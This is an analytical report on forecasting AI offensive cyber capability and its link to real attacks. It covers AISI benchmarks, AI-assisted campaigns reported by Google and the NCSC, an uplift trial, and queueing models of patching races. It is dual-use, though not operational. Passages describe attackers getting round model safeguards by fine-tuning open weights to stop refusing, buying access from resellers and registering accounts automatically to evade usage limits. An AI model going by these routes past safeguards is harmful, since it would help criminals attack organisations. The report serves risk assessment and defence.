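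Every curve comes within about 30% of every past measurement. The measured horizons are more uncertain than that, so the data can't rule out any of the curves. After 12 months, the highest forecast is almost three times the lowest. After 24 months, it is about 60 times the lowest, and the forecasts range from most of a working week to nearly a working year.

The logistic and step-change forecasts agree at 24 months only by coincidence. Growth has almost stopped by then on the logistic curve, while the horizon is still doubling every 8 months on the step-change curve. The faster-than-exponential curve becomes infinite after 31 months, because its doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into that time. It may describe the next year well, but it has to fail before the 31 months are up.

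AISI's two estimates of the doubling time, 8 months and then 4.7 months, look like evidence for the faster-than-exponential curve, though they may cover different periods. More horizon measurements would help decide between the curves, but AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, and the horizon passes that within a year on three of the four curves.

### Reasons to expect continuation or a break

The curves alone aren't enough to settle whether the pace will continue, so a forecast has to rest partly on what causes the progress. One reason to expect more progress is that hacking skill seems to depend heavily on general skill in coding and reasoning. AISI's doubling time for cyber tasks was close to the one it calculated from METR's software tasks. Cyber progress will therefore probably last at least as long as AI companies keep making their models better at programming, which they have strong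 commercial reasons to do.

Hacking tasks also suit automatic training because a crash or a captured secret shows that an attempt worked, so no human has to grade it. This training should help most with the skills that benchmarks measure, and less with finding flaws that cause no crash.

Developers can also use more computing power on each task. AISI expects performance to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, particularly for recent models. But in AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so steady gains this way require exponentially growing budgets. At GPT-6.2 Astra's cost of about $2.30 per million tokens, an attempt with 100 million tokens costs $230. Ten more doublings would raise that to about $235,000, unless prices fell.

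The same problem could slow progress in training. If half of the growth came from larger training runs, and those runs stopped growing, a doubling time of 4.7 months would become 9.4. The horizon would then grow 2.4-fold in a year instead of 5.9-fold. I don't know of a good estimate of how much of the growth in cyber skills comes from larger training runs.

If companies hold back their strongest models for longer, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the public record may show a slowdown that has not happened inside the companies. At a 4.7-month doubling time, a three-month delay makes the best public horizon about 36% shorter. AISI's access to unreleased models reduces this problem for AISI, but outsiders benefit only once it publishes. Progress can also occur between releases, as AISI noted after the newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower.

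The main reason to expect faster growth is that AI now does part of the work of AI research. If this made all progress 50% faster, a doubling time of 4.7 months would fall to 3.1, and a year's growth would rise from 5.9-fold to about 14-fold. But if computing power limits the experiments, faster researchers would mostly spend longer waiting for results, and the gain would be much smaller.

### AISI's upward revisions

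AISI has repeatedly had to revise its view toward faster progress. It shortened its estimate of the doubling time, two models then exceeded both trends, and Zero Energy did not last as long as expected. In December AISI described "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". On the same day the NCSC published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Thesis9 reports that AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing.

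Repeated revisions in one direction suggest that the forecasts were biased, because an unbiased forecaster should err in both directions. Three upward surprises in a row would happen by chance one time in eight, so AISI's record alone is not strong evidence. But forecasts of software skills have also been too low, as in Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. A forecaster correcting for this would shift the central estimate towards faster progress and widen the range, since the next error could be in the other direction.

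AISI's view that the pace is not slowing describes only what has happened so far, so it is compatible with AISI's warning that a fitted curve is not a prediction. AISI says its evidence does not show how the pace will evolve. A slowdown would also be hard to see now, because the best models already get nearly perfect scores on AISI's narrow tasks and on Zero Energy. The time and cost of each successful run could still show one, but AISI has published those figures for only two models on Zero Energy, which is enough to calculate a rate but not to see whether it is changing.

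## From finding vulnerabilities to forecasting attacks

Even a perfect forecast of what AI systems can do would not tell anyone how many attacks to expect. A newly found flaw leads to harm only if several other things also happen:

1. An attacker has access to a capable model.
2. The attacker gets a usable exploit out of it.
3. A target has not yet installed the patch.
4. The attacker has a motive to attack that target.
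5. The defenders fail to respond in time.

AI affects each of these steps differently. In 2026, patches reached record numbers months before anyone reported a clear rise in AI-assisted attacks, and those attacks mostly used weaknesses that were already known.

### Why ten times the flaws need not mean ten times the harm

The expected number of harmful attacks is the number of flaws found multiplied by the share of cases that get through each step. The numbers in this table are invented.

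| | Starting year | Ten times the flaws, owners patch first | Ten times the flaws, attackers improve too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws found | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| An attacker has a capable model | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| It yields a usable exploit | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| A worthwhile target is unpatched | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| The attacker has a motive to use this flaw | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Defenders fail to stop the attack | 50% | 50% | 75% |
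| Harmful attacks | 5 | 5 | 300 |

If only the number of flaws changed, harmful attacks would rise from 5 to 50. In the middle column they don't rise, because software owners fix most of the extra flaws early and attackers have more exploits than they have time to use. In the last column they rise 60-fold, because the same models also help attackers at other steps.

Attackers have used very few of the known flaws. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, highlighted an analysis that found confirmed exploitation of 3,769 out of 253,912 CVEs, or 1.5%. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, also found that attacks concentrate on a small subset. But the 1.5% includes only detected exploitation, and it could change if exploits become much easier to build.

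Public counts don't clearly show whether the share of flaws that attackers exploit is changing. The website Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 new CVEs in the first eight months of 2026 and 674 flaws newly listed as exploited. It warns against dividing one figure by the other, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which inflates only the first count. The second count averages 84 flaws a month, while Google's analysis of the same period gave 18. Zero Day Clock combines several catalogues and dates each flaw by when a catalogue first listed it, so its total can include flaws that attackers have used for years.

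Many break-ins don't involve a software flaw. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites figures from Verizon, which attributes 20% of breaches to exploited vulnerabilities, 22% to stolen or misused login details and 16% to phishing. If breaches through vulnerabilities rose tenfold and everything else stayed the same, total breaches would rise 2.8-fold. With the security company Mandiant's figure of 33%, they would rise about fourfold. But AI can also write phishing messages and try stolen passwords, so these estimates are not upper limits on its effect.

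### What attackers did in 2026

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* that it had, for the first time, identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. Several prominent criminal groups were planning to use the exploit, which bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source system administration tool, against many targets. Google worked with the tool's developers to disrupt the plan and thinks it may have prevented the exploit's use.

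The exploit worked only if the attacker already had a valid username and password. The flaw was a logic error, an exception the developer had written into the login check. It caused no crash, so a fuzzer would probably have missed it.

Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find the flaw and develop the exploit. Its published evidence is the style of the code, which contained textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. That is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a criminal could have found it by hand and asked a model to write the exploit.

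Google also saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known CVEs and check proofs of concept. But Google says that attackers, like everyone else, mostly use language models for research and troubleshooting. Offensive use appears more common among the users Anthropic has caught. Of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, about 560 (67.3%) had used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Banned accounts are not a representative sample of attackers, and the figure does not show how many of the tools worked.

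Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that by September software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

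On 24 November the NCSC said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) summarises the agency's post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Attackers were using agent software originally built for authorised security testing. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the NCSC said the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacks. The tools were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people working by hand. They were also noisy and so easy to detect, though later versions may not be.

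The most prominent of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October. In another campaign, an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to exploit recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the agents first took control of a real system in under four hours and later compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries. An organisation that took a week to install the patch could have been compromised before then.

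The September and November reports are compatible, since the rise may have begun just as the first one appeared. The NCSC gave no figures, so the size of the rise is unclear. AI-assisted attacks can increase without an increase in total attacks if existing attackers switch to AI tools, and noisy tools may make AI-assisted attacks easier to count. Still, the post shows that attackers had adopted AI widely enough for organisations in several sectors to report incidents. It also suggests that counts of newly found zero-days were a poor guide to this first wave, in which AI mainly made old weaknesses easier to exploit.

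### How soon attackers get the same capability

Developers of closed models can monitor users, block requests and ban accounts. Developers who publish a model's weights lose these options, since anyone can then run a private copy and train it not to refuse. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models' lag at 4 to 7 months in summer 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from short, self-contained tasks. The 7-month figure comes from a simulated network called The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. AISI considers the 7-month figure weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks.

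The capability gap between open-weight models and the best closed models may have stayed the same or grown, even though the lag in months has shortened. At AISI's earlier doubling time of 8 months, a lag of 6 to 10 months means that the best closed models have a time horizon 1.7 to 2.4 times as long. At the later estimate of 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months makes the ratio 1.8 to 2.8. The shorter lag still leaves defenders fewer months to prepare.

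AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview on CyberGym by November, at most seven months later, but that benchmark no longer separates the best models well.

Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt on a cyber range would cost $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. However, DeepSeek's model got less far on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, and repeated runs don't help if they all fail at the same step. In a fairer comparison, limited to tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's model cost $0.28.

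Attackers don't have to wait for open-weight models if they can get access to closed ones. The NCSC mentions illegal resellers of access alongside cheap open models, and Google describes services that register accounts automatically to get around usage limits. Restricting a model to approved users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and monitoring those users both make this harder.

### How much AI helps people without expertise

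The best experiment on this question is already out of date. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial that AISI commissioned and RAND ran with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. The participants were novices or had a technical background. Only half could use AI chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. All worked on simulated attacks that led from the first steps to a final objective.

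AI made little measurable difference to how many people completed an attack. On the easiest of the three attacks, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the other two, with or without AI. Novices who completed an attack were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. The effects on completion were generally not statistically significant, nor were the effects on speed.

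The trial doesn't rule out a real effect. If the two skill groups were the same size, each comparison involved about 40 people with AI and 40 without. When roughly half the people in such groups succeed, the margin of error on the difference is about 22 points either way, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect of 18 points. The harder attacks were even less informative, because a test that almost everyone fails can't reveal a small improvement.

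AI helped novices most with the first questions of each attack, which Aguirre and colleagues attribute to a mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. Safeguards hindered some participants. Half of those with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those participants needed at least three follow-ups.

A few months later, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, while the human participants had been given eight hours. Running the agents on all the challenges cost less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful hacking knowledge in their prompts and intervened only when programs stopped responding. One agent also used access that a different model had already gained, which saved time and money.

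The biggest change was from a chatbot that advises a person to an agent that does the work. However, the second study had no novices and no control group. RAND's researchers ran the agents themselves, so the conclusion that any user who can install Claude Code could do the same is plausible but untested. The targets were also undefended.

A journalist's experiment supports that inference for simple flaws. In *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), who had no coding experience, used two free AI models to find a flaw in a WordPress add-on with more than 40,000 installations. One of the models suggested what kind of software to search. Finding the flaw took six hours, and it received a CVE number. One published success is weak evidence by itself, but Lbath and colleagues found a similar pattern in wider data, which suggests that people without a track record can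 now find vulnerabilities.

### The race between finding and patching

Two mathematical models from 2026 describe what happens when AI speeds up both attackers and defenders. Their results follow from their assumptions and do not measure how AI has affected real attacks.

The first model, from *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026), treats unpatched flaws as a queue. New flaws join the queue, and each one leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. Attackers succeed more often when more flaws are open. All figures are per unit of time.

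| | New flaws | Patching capacity | Successful exploits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.06 |
| AI speeds up both sides fourfold | 20 | 10 | 8.24 |
| AI speeds up only the attackers' side | 20 | 2.5 | 13.23 |

When everything runs four times as fast, the typical number of open flaws stays the same, but four times as many exploits succeed in the same period. Matching the attackers' improvement is therefore not enough to keep the number of successful attacks constant. (The exact figures deserve little weight. If 5 flaws arrive and defenders can patch only 2.5, attackers must exploit at least 2.5 for the queue to remain stable.)

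The result depends on new flaws also arriving four times as fast. This could happen if AI writes much more code, or while a backlog of old flaws lasts. If flaws kept arriving at a rate of 5 while defenders could patch 10, the queue would usually be nearly empty and successful exploits would become rare.

Yun and colleagues also fitted their model to 4,410 real flaws in 260 open-source projects. Very long patching delays were much more common than if every unpatched flaw had the same chance of being fixed each week. An average patching time can hide these delays, which give attackers the most time.

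Cosandal and colleagues study how attackers gather around a single flaw. A flaw goes through three stages: defenders have to discover it, it waits its turn, and they patch it. Meanwhile, each attacker who works on the flaw attracts others at a rate λ, and exploits it and leaves at a rate θ. The number of attackers therefore tends to grow at the rate λ − θ. The average number of exploits per flaw is finite only if this growth rate is lower than both

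- the rate at which defenders discover flaws, and
- their spare patching capacity, which is the rate at which they can patch minus the rate at which new flaws appear.

If the number of attackers grows faster than defenders close flaws, the few flaws that stay open for a very long time accumulate so many exploits that they largely determine the average.

| | Starting point | Both sides twice as fast | The same, but attackers also exploit and leave twice as fast |
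| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in attackers | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Discovery by defenders | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Spare patching capacity | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Average exploits per flaw | 34 | No limit | About 7 |

The first two columns of figures are Cosandal and colleagues' example. Doubling the speed of both sides makes patching more than fast enough, but attackers now multiply faster than defenders discover flaws, and the average has no limit. Adding more patching capacity would not help, because discovery is now the bottleneck.

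The last column applies Cosandal and colleagues' formula to a case they don't present. In their example, AI attracts attackers twice as fast, but each attacker still takes as long as before to exploit the flaw and move on. If AI speeds that up too, the average falls from 34 to about 7, and the same doubling now improves security. The alarming result is therefore possible, but it is sensitive to how long each attacker takes. The number of exploits also can't be unlimited in practice, because attackers run out of targets. In their second version of the model, attackers gradually lose interest and the average stays finite.

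### Who gains more

The best argument that AI discovery favors defenders is that software owners can search their own code first. They have the source code, they can start before release, and they can fix what they find without telling anyone. Lbath and colleagues found some evidence that owners are doing this. The number of CVE records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold in 2026, after growing at most 1.3-fold in any year from 2019 to 2025. Owners always had access to their code, so Lbath and colleagues conclude that owners have gained the most from AI discovery so far. Part of the rise may come from owners publishing flaws they would once have fixed quietly.

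The benefit is probably uneven. Memory errors, which AI systems find most reliably, made up 36.3% of the CVEs of companies in Project Glasswing, compared with 17.3% of all CVEs, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). The companies with early access to Mythos Preview therefore stood to benefit a great deal from it. Open-source maintainers had fewer resources, and by November they had patched only 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported.

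Defenders have also adapted to automation before. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, compares AI with the hacking tools that became popular in the 2000s. Attackers and defenders both adopted those tools, and the greatest disruption tends to come before defenders adapt. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes how AI could help harden systems and detect threats.

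An attacker, however, may need only one flaw. If a system has 100 exploitable flaws and its owner has a 95% chance of finding and fixing each one, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one remains. The attacker still has to find it, and often has to get past other defences afterwards.

David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, thinks AI will help attackers more, at least in the short term. He explains why in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, which Martin summarises. An exploit either works or it doesn't, and automated tools do well with clear feedback. Defenders often have no clear sign that they have succeeded. They also lose more from mistakes, because they work on live systems. An attacker may lose nothing when an attack fails, but a bad patch can cut off a company's remote access, so a person has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it.

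The two arguments are mostly about different defenders. Chismon's applies best to organisations that run software written by others, which benefit from a vendor's discovery only once they install the patch. Whitehouse, also of the NCSC, has told them to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. Attackers can also learn from a published patch where the flaw was. AI could therefore make newly released software safer while making old versions more dangerous to run. Organisations could have prevented nearly everything in the attacks the NCSC described in November with ordinary good practice, so the outcome depends heavily on how many of them follow it.

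### From benchmark scores to expected damage

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to put numbers on the whole path from capability to harm. They built models of nine kinds of attack. In each, the expected damage per year is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

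The researchers first estimated each factor for attackers who don't use AI, drawing on threat reports, past cases and expert review. Then they estimated how the factors would change if attackers had a model with a given score on Cybench or on BountyBench, a benchmark based on flaws that companies had paid bounties for. For one kind of attack, nine security experts made the estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the other eight, the researchers used language models to simulate experts. Finally, they drew thousands of random values from the estimated ranges to produce a distribution of total damage.

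In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage, and a system that could solve every task in the benchmarks increased it much further. No single factor explained most of the increase. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and published them mainly so that experts could see where they disagree.

The weakest part is the link between a score and what attackers do. Experts can reason fairly directly from a score on a hacking puzzle to the chance that an attack succeeds, but it gives them much less evidence about how many people will take up crime or how often they will attack. Their estimates of these quantities varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. The simulated experts don't solve this problem. They usually predicted smaller increases in these quantities than the human experts did, and with more confidence.

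Errors in the four factors also multiply. If each factor could be wrong threefold in either direction, the product could be wrong about ninefold when the errors are independent, and 81-fold when they all go the same way.

Cybench is also saturated, so a risk estimate based on it can no longer rise, however much later models improve. A Cybench score doesn't show who can use the model, either. Mythos Preview got a perfect score, but criminals gained little from the model while only Anthropic's partners had access. They would gain much more from an open-weight model with the same score.

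Cybench also does not measure how much the same models help defenders, and RAND points out this omission in capture-the-flag tests generally. A score on difficult puzzles would have been a poor predictor of the attacks that the NCSC saw in autumn 2026, which needed little skill. AI mainly helped those attackers try many easy targets with little effort.
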